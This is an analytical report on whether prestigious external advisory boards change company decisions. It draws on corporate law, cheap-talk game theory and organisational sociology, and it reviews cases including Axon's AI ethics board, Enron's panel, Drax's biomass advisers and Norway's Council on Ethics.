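# Do prestigious external advisory boards influence AI companies? The evidence from AI, climate and finance

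## What external advisory boards are and how to judge their influence

An external advisory board is a standing group of people from outside a company who give it advice that it may ignore. Such boards are also called councils, panels or commissions. Large companies in many industries have them. Unilever formed one in 2015 to guide and criticise its sustainability strategy, and the bank Santander chose the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers to head its own, according to Jessica Gentile and John Thompson's *Creating an advisory board* (2017), a guide from the executive search firm Heidrick & Struggles. AI companies have also recruited well-known outsiders to advise on ethics, safety, mental health, economics and national security. For example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, appointed a council on its users' well-being, and Axon, which sells Tasers and body cameras to the police, set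 up an ethics board in 2018.

Reliable counts of these boards are hard to find. The Advisory Board Centre, an organisation that serves the advisory-board trade, estimates that about 660,000 are active worldwide. Andrew Kakabadse and Nada Kakabadse, two professors at Henley Business School, repeat this estimate in Board Agenda and report that there is little research into what the boards contribute.

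### How advisers differ from directors, auditors and regulators

A company's directors are legally in charge of it. In Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate, the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors* puts a corporation's business under the direction of its board. Shareholders elect the directors and can in most cases remove them by majority vote, with or without cause. Directors owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care, as the state's guide, *The Delaware Way*, explains. A board committee is a smaller group of the same directors, and it can use most of the full board's powers. A safety committee of directors can therefore stop a product launch if the board has given it that authority, while a safety council of outsiders can only recommend stopping it.

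An auditor examines a company's accounts and gives investors an opinion on them. The company pays the auditor, which creates a conflict of interest that the US Congress tried to reduce after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. The US securities regulator's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees* (SEC, 2003) requires a committee of independent directors to hire, pay and oversee a listed company's auditor. Committee members may not take consulting or advisory fees from the company, and the ban covers fees to a member's spouse or law firm. Advisory boards have no equivalent rule, and a fee that would disqualify someone from an audit committee is a normal way to pay an adviser.

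A company cannot choose or dismiss its regulator, and the regulator can impose sanctions. The SEC, for example, enforced its audit rule by forbidding stock exchanges from listing companies that did not comply.

Outsiders can also obtain formal power, meaning a right to decide, block or appoint that is written into a company's rules or an agreement. Under Delaware law, for example, a company's certificate of incorporation (its founding document) can give the holders of one class of shares the right to elect directors. A few AI companies have given outsiders such powers, and the bodies that hold them are not advisory boards in the strict sense.

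The law regulates advisory boards much less. The National Association of Corporate Directors, a US body, notes in *Advisory Boards* (2024) that no legal requirements apply to setting one up, so the founding documents vary widely. Lawyers warn that an adviser who begins to take decisions may acquire a director's liabilities. In the UK, such a person can count as a "shadow director", according to *The Role of Corporate Advisory Boards* by the law firm LegalVision. Ralph Ward, who edits a newsletter for directors, gives US companies a similar warning in Boardroom INSIDER's *Advisory Board Agreements* (2019). He recommends a written agreement that keeps advisers out of management and denies them any power to commit the company. This protects the advisers but also keeps them at a distance from decisions.

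However, the Delaware Code gives directors a modest reason to listen to an advisory board. It protects directors who rely in good faith on an expert whom the company chose with reasonable care. This protection does not extend to directors who reject the expert's advice.

### What advisers sign and what they see

The company usually picks the members. Gentile and Thompson suggest that the chair, the lead director or the chief executive propose names and that the full board of directors approve them. Under Ward's checklist in Boardroom INSIDER, advisers serve at will, so the company can end their appointments at any time. They also sign clauses on confidentiality, conflicts of interest and intellectual property. Pay varies widely, and young companies often pay in shares.

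The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) describes its members' terms in unusual detail. Axon chose the first members after consulting some of them, and existing members suggested later recruits. Each member could claim travel costs and an honorarium of $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, or $15,000 for attending both. Some members declined the honorarium or gave it to charity.

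Advisers depend on the company for most of what they know about it. Boards typically meet two to four times a year, and Gentile and Thompson tell companies to keep members informed between meetings but to withhold information that belongs only with the directors. This gives the company agenda control, the ability to choose which questions reach its advisers and when. Agenda control can do harm even when the company acts in good faith. The Axon AI Ethics Board reported that company presentations took up much of its early meetings, and that it once learned of a product in development only shortly before members were to discuss it. The members attributed this to the usual rush of briefing a new group. Axon then began sending material in advance, and the members said it never refused them information they asked for.

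### Why companies form boards and why people join

Companies usually say they set up advisory boards to gain expertise. Gentile and Thompson cite figures from their firm, Heidrick & Struggles, showing that of 421 directors newly appointed in one year, about 10% had any digital or social media experience and about 6% had any experience with financial or cyber risk. An advisory board can supply that knowledge and give the chief executive high-level contacts. Heidrick & Struggles recruits board members, so it has an interest in the argument. The Kakabadses, in Board Agenda, add that a company gets experienced people this way without paying them as directors. They also suspect a less open motive, that a chief executive may use friendly advisers to persuade the directors of a view he or she already holds. They argue this from general experience and give no company examples.

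Boards also lend legitimacy, which companies want most when they are in trouble. *Well-being meets Wild West*, from the research firm EMARKETER, judged that OpenAI's well-being council was probably a response to pressure from regulators and parents, citing a wrongful-death lawsuit. OpenAI's announcement, *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI*, presented the council as a source of expertise and said that OpenAI remained responsible for its own decisions. A defensive motive does not settle whether the advice will matter, because a company under pressure may want only the members' names or may have more reason than usual to listen.

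Prominent people have little to lose by joining an advisory board. Gentile and Thompson mention that members don't have a director's liability, attend few meetings and get the chance to meet one another. Status also matters to members. The Kakabadses cite a 2018 inquiry into the boards of British government departments, whose members rarely challenged the minister in the chair, partly because they hoped for an honour. This evidence may carry over poorly to companies, which can't award honours.

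Most of Axon's advisers gave more public-spirited reasons for joining. The company had promised them independence and access to information, and they saw a chance to influence how the police use technology. Nine of them repeated in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they had joined to influence the company's direction. Most of the civil-liberties and racial-justice advocates whom Axon invited at the start declined, some because of the confidentiality agreement. Any board is made up of people who thought it worth joining, so their accounts of it are likely to lean towards optimism.

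### Three readings

Observers hold three different views of the same boards. Some think companies do what they would have done anyway and use the boards to benefit from the advisers' good names. Others think the boards influence companies in private, so outsiders cannot see their successes. A third group thinks the boards have little effect except under certain conditions.

These views lead to different expectations. If the boards are window dressing, companies should follow their advice only when it requires little sacrifice. If the boards exert influence in private, internal papers that come out through lawsuits, leaks or memoirs should show executives changing their plans after hearing from advisers. If their influence depends on conditions, it should be concentrated in companies that share some feature.

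### Influence as a comparison

Influence is the difference between what a company did and what it would have done without the advice. Researchers can observe what the company did, but they have to infer what it would have done otherwise. Even when a company does what its advisers recommended, it might have done so anyway.

Axon shows how hard it is to judge a board's influence. In 2019 the Axon AI Ethics Board recommended that the company not develop products that match faces against a database, whether on body cameras or in its evidence software. Axon pledged to follow the advice on body cameras, according to *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members* in the trade publication Biometric Update. The board's own report also recorded Axon's assurance that none of its staff were then working on face matching for a product, although the company was following the research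 closely. Axon may therefore have given up something it had no immediate plan to build. The pledge could still have had an effect later, by making it more embarrassing to start. Evidence of what Axon originally wanted to do, such as a product plan or budget from before the advice, would settle the question.

Five grades cover the possible findings. Each grade applies to a single decision, since a board may change one decision and lose the next.

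| Grade | What happened | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed decision | The advice moved the company away from its first preference | A record of the earlier preference, and an account that ties the change to the advice |
| Matching outcome | The company did what the advisers recommended, but other causes can explain it | The advice, the decision, and a rival cause such as a lawsuit, a new law, a staff protest or a lack of any contrary plan |
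| Details only | The main decision stood, and the advice altered its wording, features or timing | Successive versions, or a credible account of the changes |
| No public trace | Outsiders cannot tell what the advice was or what became of it | None; the grade records ignorance |
| Override | The company decided against advice that it had received | The advice, with a date before the decision |

On the facts above, Axon's pledge counts as a matching outcome. It would count as a changed decision if there were evidence that Axon had earlier planned to sell face matching.

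A company can override its advisers only after they have given advice. If it announces a product without asking them, it has used agenda control, which may be worse but is not an override. The grades also don't measure whether the advice was good, and a company that overrides its advisers may be right to do so.

### How boards end, and what silence means

A board is active if it still meets, publishes or takes on members. It is replaced if another body takes over its work, and completed if it closes because it has finished its task. The Kakabadses report in Board Agenda that some boards now last only three to 18 months because the company wanted help with one project, and the end of such a board is no sign of failure. A board is dissolved if the company or the board's members end it before the work is finished. It is inactive if the public record shows no meeting, publication or appointment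 for a stated period and nobody has announced its end, though it may still be meeting.

Advisory boards can easily become inactive. The lawyer Denson Franklin told Boardroom INSIDER that they typically have no end date, so nobody has to decide whether to renew or close them. But a lack of public news is weak evidence that a board has stopped working, because a board that meets twice a year routinely goes six months between meetings, and companies have no general duty to disclose that a meeting took place.

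A year of public silence is only weak evidence that a board is defunct, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that a board is equally likely to be working or defunct, that 80% of working boards show nothing in public in a given year, and that defunct boards never show anything. One silent year then raises the chance that the board is defunct from 50% to about 56%. Three silent years would raise it to about 66% if each year were an independent test. The years are not independent, because a working board that never publishes will be silent every year, so the true figure is lower. Silence is much stronger evidence when the board used to publish regularly or has missed the date for a promised report.

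Failures are also easier to find than successes. A resignation in protest leads to a public statement and news coverage, but when a company drops a product on its advisers' recommendation, there is usually nothing to report. Confidentiality rules can keep such successes hidden permanently. The Axon AI Ethics Board explained that its members could discuss a product once Axon had made it public, but needed the company's consent to discuss one that never reached production. They said that Axon had approved every such request they knew of, and they believed that their deliberations had changed which products it developed. Even the nine members who resigned in 2022 wrote, in the Policing Project statement, that they had for a time seen their influence in some of Axon's decisions.

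The same agreements also hide advice that companies rejected in private. Companies like to publicise the advice they follow, and advisers' reputations benefit when people believe they had influence. A count of famous cases will therefore contain too many public quarrels, but assuming that the hidden cases are mostly successes would not correct it. Better evidence comes from settings where the rules require both the advice and the company's response to be recorded, whichever way the company decides.

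## Theory of when a company heeds its advisers

Economists and sociologists have studied when decision makers listen to advice they are free to ignore. Their work suggests where to look for an advisory board's influence in companies' records. Whether a company listens depends largely on how far the advisers' aims differ from its own and on what it loses by ignoring them.

### Advice between parties with different aims

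*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard model of advice. A well-informed adviser sends a message to a decision maker, whose choice affects them both. The message costs nothing to send and the decision maker cannot check it, so economists call it cheap talk.

In the simplest version, applied to a company, a new product carries a risk between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Only the adviser knows the risk. The company chooses a level of caution and wants it to equal the risk. The adviser wants it to equal the risk plus b, the adviser's bias, which both sides know. Each side loses the square of the gap between the caution chosen and the caution it wanted.

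Under these conditions, an adviser will not keep reporting exact risks honestly. Suppose b is 0.1 and the company believes whatever number it hears. An adviser who sees a risk of 0.5 will report 0.6 to get the preferred level of caution. Once the company learns to subtract 0.1, the adviser will report 0.7, and soon the company can learn nothing about the risk from the number. The adviser can still credibly tell the company which of a few broad ranges contains the risk, because exaggerating by a whole range would usually produce more caution than the adviser wants.

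An adviser who sees a risk on the border between two ranges must be equally content with either message. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out how this condition makes each range 4b longer than the one below it. If N ranges add up to 1, the lowest has length (1 − 2N(N−1)b)/N. That length is positive only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1, so the most informative advice possible uses the largest whole number of ranges for which this holds.

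With b = 0.1, two messages give 0.4, which passes, and three give 1.2, which fails. The lower range has length (1 − 0.4)/2, so the split falls at 0.3. The company chooses the middle of whichever range the adviser reports, which is 0.15 for "low risk" and 0.65 for "high risk". An adviser who sees a risk of exactly 0.3 wants caution of 0.4, halfway between those two choices, and so is indifferent between the messages.

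Two messages are possible only if 4b is below 1, so the adviser can convey nothing once b reaches 1/4. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives a general formula that implies the same limit. The table shows how quickly the value of advice falls as b approaches 1/4. Its last column gives the share of the company's expected squared error that the best possible advice removes. For b = 0.1, the remaining error is 0.3³ + 0.7³, or 37% of the original.

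| Adviser's bias b | Messages | Error removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

These are upper limits. If the company expects the advice to be empty, the adviser has no reason to choose words carefully, so even a nearly unbiased adviser may convey nothing. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

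Real advisers may reveal more than the model predicts. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which people often did. When they gave language models the adviser's role, the models mostly reported the true value plus their bias, which a listener could subtract. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Olszewski in which an adviser who cares enough about seeming honest reveals everything. Well-known advisers have such reputations to protect. The paper also reports a result by Krishna and Morgan that several rounds of conversation can convey more than a single message, which favours boards in regular contact with the company over boards that deliver one report.

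### Why an objection from a friend counts for more

A company knows which way its advisers lean, so it interprets the same advice differently depending on who gives it. Calvert, a political scientist, showed in 1985 that a rational decision maker can have good reason to consult people who share its leanings, even when their advice is no easier to get. In *When biased advice is a good thing*, Myers (1998) applied Calvert's argument to foreign policy and argued that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to dangers in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot.

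An example with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 10% of a company's planned products are harmful. A critic objects to 90% of the harmful products but also to 40% of the harmless ones. A friend objects to only half of the harmful products and to 5% of the harmless ones. If the critic objects to a product, the chance that it is harmful rises from 10% to 20%. If the friend objects, it rises to about 53%. The friend's objection is therefore stronger evidence of harm, even though the friend misses more of the harmful products.

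However, companies also choose advisers with an audience in mind. Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, modelled a policy maker who favours a project and may need parliament's approval for it. An adviser with the same leaning is best for learning whether the project is worthwhile, but one closer to parliament's view can help persuade a sceptical parliament. The policy maker will ignore an adviser too strongly opposed to the project. For example, suppose a project is worth 0.5 on average to the policy maker, give or take up to 1, and −0.2 on average to the adviser. After the adviser recommends against it, the policy maker still expects to gain 0.1 and would go ahead if free to do so.

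A company that wants to reassure the public therefore has reason to appoint more critical advisers than it would if it only wanted information, but it then has less reason to follow their advice. In Letterie and Swank's model, parliament can block the project, so a negative recommendation can stop it even when the policy maker is unconvinced. The public can rarely block a company's products this way.

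*Optimal Decisions of a Rational Agent* (2020) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to the case for friendly advisers. In its model, people who combine reports from several biased sources are least likely to err when those sources are biased against the outcome that seemed likely beforehand. The model gives all mistakes the same weight, but a company that loses far more from a harmful launch than from a needless delay would have to weigh them differently, so neither result settles whom it should appoint.

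### When is it cheaper to ignore the advice?

Advice can change a decision by informing the company or by making it costly to go ahead. A simple rule combines these effects. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and does not come from the published models. The company goes ahead if

G > qH + pR

Here G is the company's gain from going ahead, q is the chance of harm given the advice, and H is the company's loss if the harm occurs. If the company overrides its advisers, p is the chance that their dissent becomes public and R is the company's loss if it does.

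Suppose G is 50, H is 150 and the critic has objected, so q is 0.2. The expected harm is 30. Public dissent would cost the company 100. If the chance of publicity is 0.1, the total expected cost is 40, which is less than G, and the company goes ahead. If the chance is 0.5, the cost is 80 and it stops. The total cost equals G when the chance of publicity is 0.2, so that is the tipping point.

Confidentiality can therefore reverse a decision without changing anyone's view of the product. An agreement that lowers p from 0.5 to 0.1 leads the company to launch instead of stopping. Confidentiality matters much less when the objection is convincing on its own. After the friend's objection, q is about 0.53 and the expected harm alone is 79, so the company stops even in complete secrecy.

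H includes only the harm that the company counts because of lawsuits, lost customers or its managers' consciences. If the same product's harm to society would be 600, an adviser who counts all of it calculates an expected harm of 120, while the company calculates 30. They can therefore disagree about the launch even if they agree on every fact about the product.

Publicity also has drawbacks for advisers. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* models how witnesses can increase an adviser's effective bias, which makes the advice less precise. In one case, witnesses raise a bias of 0.21, which would allow two distinct messages in private, to about 0.25, just past the limit at which the adviser can convey no information.

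The prospect of publicity also gives the company a reason not to consult the critic. Without any advice, the product in the example is worth 50 minus an expected harm of 15, or 35. If the company consults the critic and the chance of publicity is 0.5, it will cancel the product 45% of the time, and the product's expected value falls to 26. Consulting the friend instead raises the expected value from 35 to about 38, because the friend's rare objections prevent launches that the company would regret. A company that cares only about its own gains and losses will therefore consult friends and avoid critics, unless outsiders would notice and punish it for leaving critics out.

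Prestige increases R, the company's loss from public dissent, because newspapers and regulators take more notice when a famous adviser objects. At a 0.1 chance of publicity, R would have to reach 200 before the critic's objection stopped the launch. But prestige also benefits the company as soon as it announces the board, before the members have given any advice. Suppose that the announcement is worth 30 and that the members' fame adds 50 to R. With a 0.1 chance of publicity, that fame adds an average loss of 5 to each override, so the company could override the board six times before the added losses matched the initial gain. When the company decides whether to follow the board's advice, it already has the 30 and will leave it out of the calculation. If a public resignation could destroy that early goodwill, the loss would count toward R, and prestige would make the company more likely to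 follow the advice.

### Decoupling

The rule assumes that advice reaches the people who decide. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained why it may not. They argued that organisations adopt many structures because society expects them to, whether or not the structures help with the work. For example, a university that hires a Nobel Prize winner may attract grants and students, but the expense does little for its immediate teaching. Prestigious consultants, they wrote, can likewise be hard to justify by productivity but still be important for legitimacy.

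Such structures often conflict with practical work. Organisations manage the conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the visible structure but making daily decisions without it. According to Meyer and Rowan, they make goals vague, avoid measuring results and turn inspection into a ceremony. In their example, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore their cure rates. A company could decouple an advisory board in the same way by publicising the board's members and meetings but keeping no record of which recommendations the company adopted.

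Decoupling doesn't require bad faith. Meyer and Rowan thought that people inside decoupled organisations often work sincerely to make things function, and that trust between them can be useful. They observed that outsiders, including accreditors and government agencies, tend to accept the formal structure at face value. They expected decoupling to be most common where results are hard to assess, as they are in much AI safety work. Their article makes a theoretical argument with examples, so it gives reason to suspect decoupling at AI companies but cannot show how common it is there.

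### Exit and voice

An adviser whose objections have no effect can keep arguing or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options voice and exit in a 1970 book. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* explains that leaving can improve a group by signalling dissatisfaction. Hirschman (1980) later argued that voice has an advantage when nobody yet knows how to meet a pressing demand, because it supplies detailed information while silent exit supplies almost none. He pointed to American universities that owned shares in companies whose conduct they disliked. They generally kept the shares and pressed management to change, and a book by scholars at Yale recommended selling only after other efforts had failed. Advisers are in a weaker position than those shareholders because they have no votes.

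The possibility of exit can strengthen voice. In Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, an organisation's leaders can prevent a damaging exit by changing policy, and members with a say in policy receive a share of the benefit. In the example with the critic, a launch without public dissent is worth 20 to the company, so it would accept changes that left it up to 20 worse off to keep the critic from speaking out. The likely result is a compromise in which the company launches the product with different features or at a later date.

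A threat to resign works only if the company expects the adviser to explain the departure. City Ethics, a site on local government ethics, argues that a resignation has little or no effect unless the person speaks out afterwards. Officials who agree to keep the process secret give up their strongest leverage. Clark (2022) reviewed the resignations of more than 100 US federal officials during the first Trump administration and concluded that concerted action was most powerful when several senior officials threatened to resign together. Part-time advisers don't run parts of a company the way those officials ran parts of the government, so the company loses little except reputation when they leave.

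Scholars disagree about whether easy exit is the main source of power. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* criticises recent work that traces power entirely to the ability to leave easily, and argues that people with limited exits have more reason to organise and speak up. An adviser loses almost nothing by leaving a board, which makes a threat to resign believable but gives the adviser less reason to stay for a long argument. Members who stay and keep quiet do not necessarily agree with the company. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* shows that people who appear loyal may lack the power to do anything else.

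### Seven ways to lose influence

The most direct way for a company to avoid unwelcome advice is to control the board's agenda, consulting critics on small decisions but not large ones. Outsiders would then find agendas full of minor questions and major products in the board's field that it never discussed. A single late briefing, like the one at Axon, is weak evidence of agenda control.

Advisers often know less about a product than the company's staff do, because they rely on the company for information. The roles in Crawford and Sobel's model are then reversed. The company is the informed party and favours less caution, and its briefings may offer only broad reassurance. Signs of this would be refused requests for data, reports based entirely on company presentations, and advice that members revise after a leak or lawsuit reveals more.

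A company may consult the board after it has made up its mind. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* examines an argument from psychology for why this timing matters. According to this argument, people want accuracy before a choice and know that a one-sided search for information could mislead them. After the choice, a one-sided search can no longer make it worse, so they have less reason to avoid one. Late consultation would be visible from dates, for example if the company signed a contract or set a launch date before the board first met on the subject.

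In the decision rule, confidentiality lowers the chance that dissent becomes public. Signs of it appear in advisers' contracts and in resignations without stated reasons. Stronger evidence would be a lawsuit that later revealed rejected advice no member had publicly mentioned.

Many boards depend on one executive who set them up and brings their advice to the people who decide, and that executive may leave. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, modelled a leader who can consult a loyal adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. Each consultation uses resources, and having two advisers makes it harder to keep either one truthful. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader first drops the loyal adviser to keep the informed one truthful, and later drops the informed one instead. Migrow and colleagues conclude that a new leader whose views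 differ greatly from a predecessor's should dismiss even highly competent advisers. If a company's board follows this pattern, its meetings and publications should become less frequent soon after the executive leaves, even if its members and subject stay the same.

Prominent board members have little time. They may leave papers unread, miss meetings or let company staff do the drafting, and the company can then lose interest in the board without rejecting any of its advice. Attendance records and a falling number of specific recommendations would show this.

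Finally, the company's gain from ignoring the advice can grow. If a new competitor or a large contract raises that gain from 50 to 100, the company will override the critic even when the chance of publicity is 0.5, because the expected loss is still only 80. A sign of this would be that the company reverses its earlier practice soon after the commercial change, with no new evidence that the product is safer.

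Several of these causes can operate at once, which makes them hard to separate. For example, a sponsor may leave because the company has changed its strategy, and the same change may have made the board's advice more expensive to follow.

### Where influence should appear

On this account, advisers should have the most influence when the company is already close to indifferent, because a small change in the expected consequences can then change its decision. They should also have more influence when they know something the company does not, broadly share its aims, and give their opinion before it has committed money. Advisers whose aims differ greatly from the company's should have influence mainly where they can publish, or where someone with formal power listens to them. Fame should help a board more when its members are not bound by confidentiality. Where these conditions are missing,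 companies are likely to follow advice that is easy to adopt, alter some details and override the rest.

This account would be less plausible if companies gave up large profits as readily on the advice of confidential boards of critics as on that of boards that publish, with no lawsuit, law or staff protest to explain it. It would also be less plausible if boards usually kept their influence after their sponsors left and the cost of compliance rose sharply, or if companies overrode friendly and hostile advisers equally often on comparable questions.

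Such comparisons can mislead, because a company that lets its advisers publish may have been more willing to listen from the start. Researchers can also make the decision rule fit almost any outcome if they estimate the costs after they know the decision. A fair test has to take the costs from documents written before the decision, such as sales forecasts and the advisers' agreements.

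## Case histories from climate and finance

Advisory boards in climate and finance are said to have gone quiet after prominent launches, which would be a reason to expect little from similar boards at AI companies. The public record of six bodies allows a rough test of this.

### Three boards that disappeared

Deutsche Bank formed a Climate Change Advisory Board in 2008, with members as eminent as those of any AI company's council. A hostile blog post, *Why is UN Climate chief officially advising Deutsche Bank on investments* (2010), lists several, including Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the UN's scientific panel on climate change; Hans Joachim Schellnhuber, who founded Germany's Potsdam Institute for climate research; Amory Lovins, the chairman of the Rocky Mountain Institute; Lord Browne, a former chief executive of BP; and Lord Oxburgh, a former chairman of Shell. The post objected that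 Pachauri was advising a bank on investments whose success depended on his panel's findings.

Some members also had a commercial interest in climate investment. Browne was by then a managing partner at Riverstone, an energy investment firm, and Oxburgh advised another investment firm, Climate Change Capital. A bank that wants to sell climate investments and a board that wants more money invested in them already largely agree. Any recommendation the bank followed would therefore probably count only as a matching outcome.

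In November 2010, the economist Henderson (2010), a critic of mainstream climate policy, complained that the board had apparently taken a political position on the bank's behalf. He relied on a Financial Times report that 68 investors with $415 billion in assets had urged Californians to keep the state's climate law, and that "Deutsche Bank Climate Advisers" was among the signatories. An advisory board does not manage assets, so the signatory was more likely one of the bank's investment units. Henderson's complaint shows that people still talked about the board in late 2010, but it is weak evidence that the board was doing anything.

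No later mention of the board has been found, although the bank's annual reports may contain some. It is also unclear what the members were paid, how often they met and what they recommended. A board this prominent would almost certainly have left many traces if it had worked for another 15 years, so it is fair to call it inactive. The reason is unknown. The executive who sponsored it may have moved on, the bank may have lost interest in the subject after the financial crisis, or everyone involved may have considered the work finished.

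Theodore Roosevelt IV became chairman of Lehman Brothers' Council on Climate Change in February 2007, according to a biography published by C2ES, a US climate policy organisation. He had worked at Lehman since 1972, so an insider led the council. The Belfer Center's *Lehman Brothers Climate Change Workshop, New York City* describes the council's purpose as bringing together leaders from industry, policy and academia to discuss what climate change meant for politics and business. The council held its first summit in New York on 6 and 7 December 2007. The speakers included the Harvard economist Robert Stavins and James Connaughton, who chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality.

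Lehman filed for bankruptcy nine months later. Roosevelt went on to lead a clean-technology initiative at Barclays, according to the World Economic Forum's *Theodore Roosevelt IV*. No announcement of the council's end is known, nor is any list of its members, record of their pay or recommendation to the bank. This evidence suggests that the council was more a conference host than a source of advice. We can't infer from its disappearance whether Lehman would have listened to it.

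Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, paid a panel of well-known people to talk to its executives. The economist Paul Krugman joined the panel in early 1999 and resigned that autumn when he agreed to write for the New York Times. In an essay on his website, *My connection with Enron, one more time*, he names five other members. Larry Lindsey and Robert Zoellick later became officials in the George W. Bush administration. The others were Pankaj Ghemawat, a professor of strategy at Harvard, the economist Irwin Stelzer and the journalist William Kristol.

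Enron offered Krugman $50,000 for a year in which he would spend four days in Houston. He received $37,500 because he left before the last quarterly payment. He thought the fee unremarkable, since he normally charged $20,000 for a one-hour business speech in Boston or New York. Bad weather cancelled one of the year's two meetings. The other was in effect a seminar on world affairs, without Enron's own business on the agenda, and Krugman spoke about the Asian financial crisis.

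After Enron's collapse, Krugman told the New York Times that the panel had "no function that I was aware of" and that he had come to see it as part of how Enron built its image (The Washington Times, 2002). In the essay, he wrote that as far as he knew at the time, the executives genuinely wanted to learn something. The two accounts are compatible because he came to the first view only later. He also had a reason to stress how ordinary the arrangement was, since he was defending himself against critics who suspected that the money had bought his goodwill.

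Whichever account is right, the panel had no chance to influence Enron's conduct, because it could not warn the company about its bookkeeping if the meetings dealt with Asian currencies. This is a clear case of agenda control, though not necessarily in bad faith, because a company can pay for briefings on world affairs without pretending to seek oversight. Enron got less from the members' prestige than it might have hoped. Krugman had written warmly about its energy trading in Fortune in 1999, disclosing his place on the panel, but by January 2001 he was criticising the company in the New York Times.

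### Drax and the words "carbon neutral"

Drax, a British power company, burns wood pellets at a large power station near Selby in northern England. Burning wood releases carbon dioxide, but companies that call it carbon neutral argue that growing forests absorb as much as the burning emits. Whether they do depends on which trees are cut, how fast new ones grow and what would have happened to the forest otherwise. The carbon-neutral claim matters commercially because Drax receives public subsidies for generating renewable power. Wild Europe, a group that campaigns against burning forest wood, puts those subsidies at about £1.5 billion for 2021 and 2022 combined in its article *Shadow on future of bioenergy*.

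Drax set up an Independent Advisory Board in 2019. Its founding announcement named Sir John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser to the British government, as chairman and the zoologist Lord Krebs as his deputy. The other members were Virginia Dale of the University of Tennessee, the climate economist Sam Fankhauser and Elena Schmidt, who worked for a body that sets standards for sustainable biomass. Forest Research, the UK's main organisation for forest science, also sent a representative. In Drax's *About the board*, Krebs says the members' job is to advise on the state of contested evidence and act as a "critical friend". Their pay is unclear.

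Drax's Independent Advisory Board is much better documented than Deutsche Bank's. After its first meeting, on 15 November 2019, the board sent the chief executive a letter with its findings and recommendations. A later letter covered four meetings between September 2020 and February 2021, and the chief executive replied in writing eleven weeks after the letter's date. In the reply, Drax (2021) welcomed the board's scrutiny of the policy's climate impacts, of biodiversity in the forests of the south-eastern United States and of carbon accounting. The company was therefore letting the board examine questions central to its business.

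In 2022 the board advised Drax to "reassess its criteria" for deciding what counts as carbon neutral. Sky News reported this in April 2023 from a summary of the board's meetings and letters, and Bioenergy News quoted the Sky report. The board also recommended that Drax move away from saying that biomass is carbon neutral or that forest carbon stocks are stable or increasing. *A Good Week for Forests, a Bad Week for Bioenergy*, a blog post by the US environmental group NRDC, adds that the board told Drax to stop claiming that it burned only waste.

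In a half-year update, Drax (2023) recorded Beddington's note that the board's members felt Sky News had significantly misinterpreted their discussion, but the update doesn't explain how. The members may have meant that the phrase needed better support, and campaigners may have turned this into a verdict on the whole industry. But the published wording is specific, a chairman who wants to keep working with a company has reason to calm a public row, and the update is Drax's own document. The safest conclusion is that the board advised Drax to change how it described its product, and that the members did not want outsiders to read this as a rejection of the business.

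Drax's response to the advice is less clear, so this case falls under "no public trace", even though the advice itself is public.

The outcomes of the board's smaller recommendations are clearer. In the first half of 2023 the board asked for more detailed guidance in Drax's policy on buying wood, and Drax responded by adding further consultation with outsiders and staff. In 2025 the board commented on an online tool for tracking biomass, and Drax (2026) reported that it had adopted the recommendations before publishing the tool. Both cases count as "details only". The evidence for both comes from Drax, which chooses what to include in its updates.

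The board is still active, and met online in August 2025 and in person that November. Krebs succeeded Beddington as chairman in 2024, and Sir Ian Boyd took over for 2026. During 2025 the chairman and vice-chairman also spoke with Drax's directors, and the whole board met the executive committee, a level of direct access to decision-makers that few advisory boards can show.

But the board's recent agenda looks less contentious than its 2021 agenda. The November 2025 meeting discussed a nature reserve, public outreach, the layout of a website that collects evidence, and the role of science in the company's "narrative". The August meeting covered new regulations, including the European Union's rules on deforestation. A company that wanted to avoid another dispute about carbon neutrality might well steer its advisers towards such subjects. But the board may have finished the harder work earlier,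 and short summaries can leave out awkward discussions.

The advisory board could only send a letter, whereas the energy regulator, Ofgem, obtained an independent audit. Ofgem had found that Drax misreported data about its wood for the year to March 2022. Drax paid £25 million into a redress fund, resubmitted the data and agreed to the audit, according to Ofgem's *Progress update on independent audit of Drax*. The audited data covered 98% of the global supply chain for 2023 to 2024. The two cases don't measure influence on the same question, because Ofgem's dispute with Drax was about data and not about the phrase "carbon neutral".

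### Norway's Council on Ethics

Norway has by far the best record of advice and response. Its central bank, Norges Bank, manages the Government Pension Fund Global, a sovereign wealth fund worth about $2.1 trillion. The Norwegian Ministry of Finance's *The Council on Ethics* explains that a royal decree established the Council on 19 November 2004 to judge whether particular investments conflict with the fund's ethical guidelines. Unlike a corporate advisory board, the Council gets its mandate from the Ministry of Finance, so Norges Bank, which receives the advice, does not control the agenda.

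The Council also has resources that most advisory boards lack. The Council on Ethics' *Annual Report 2025* lists nine staff, a budget of 20.3 million kroner (about $2 million) and 15 meetings. The five members at the start of 2025 included a former chief executive of the aluminium producer Norsk Hydro, a former deputy governor of Norges Bank, a plant ecologist and a specialist in the law of war. It is unclear how much the members are paid.

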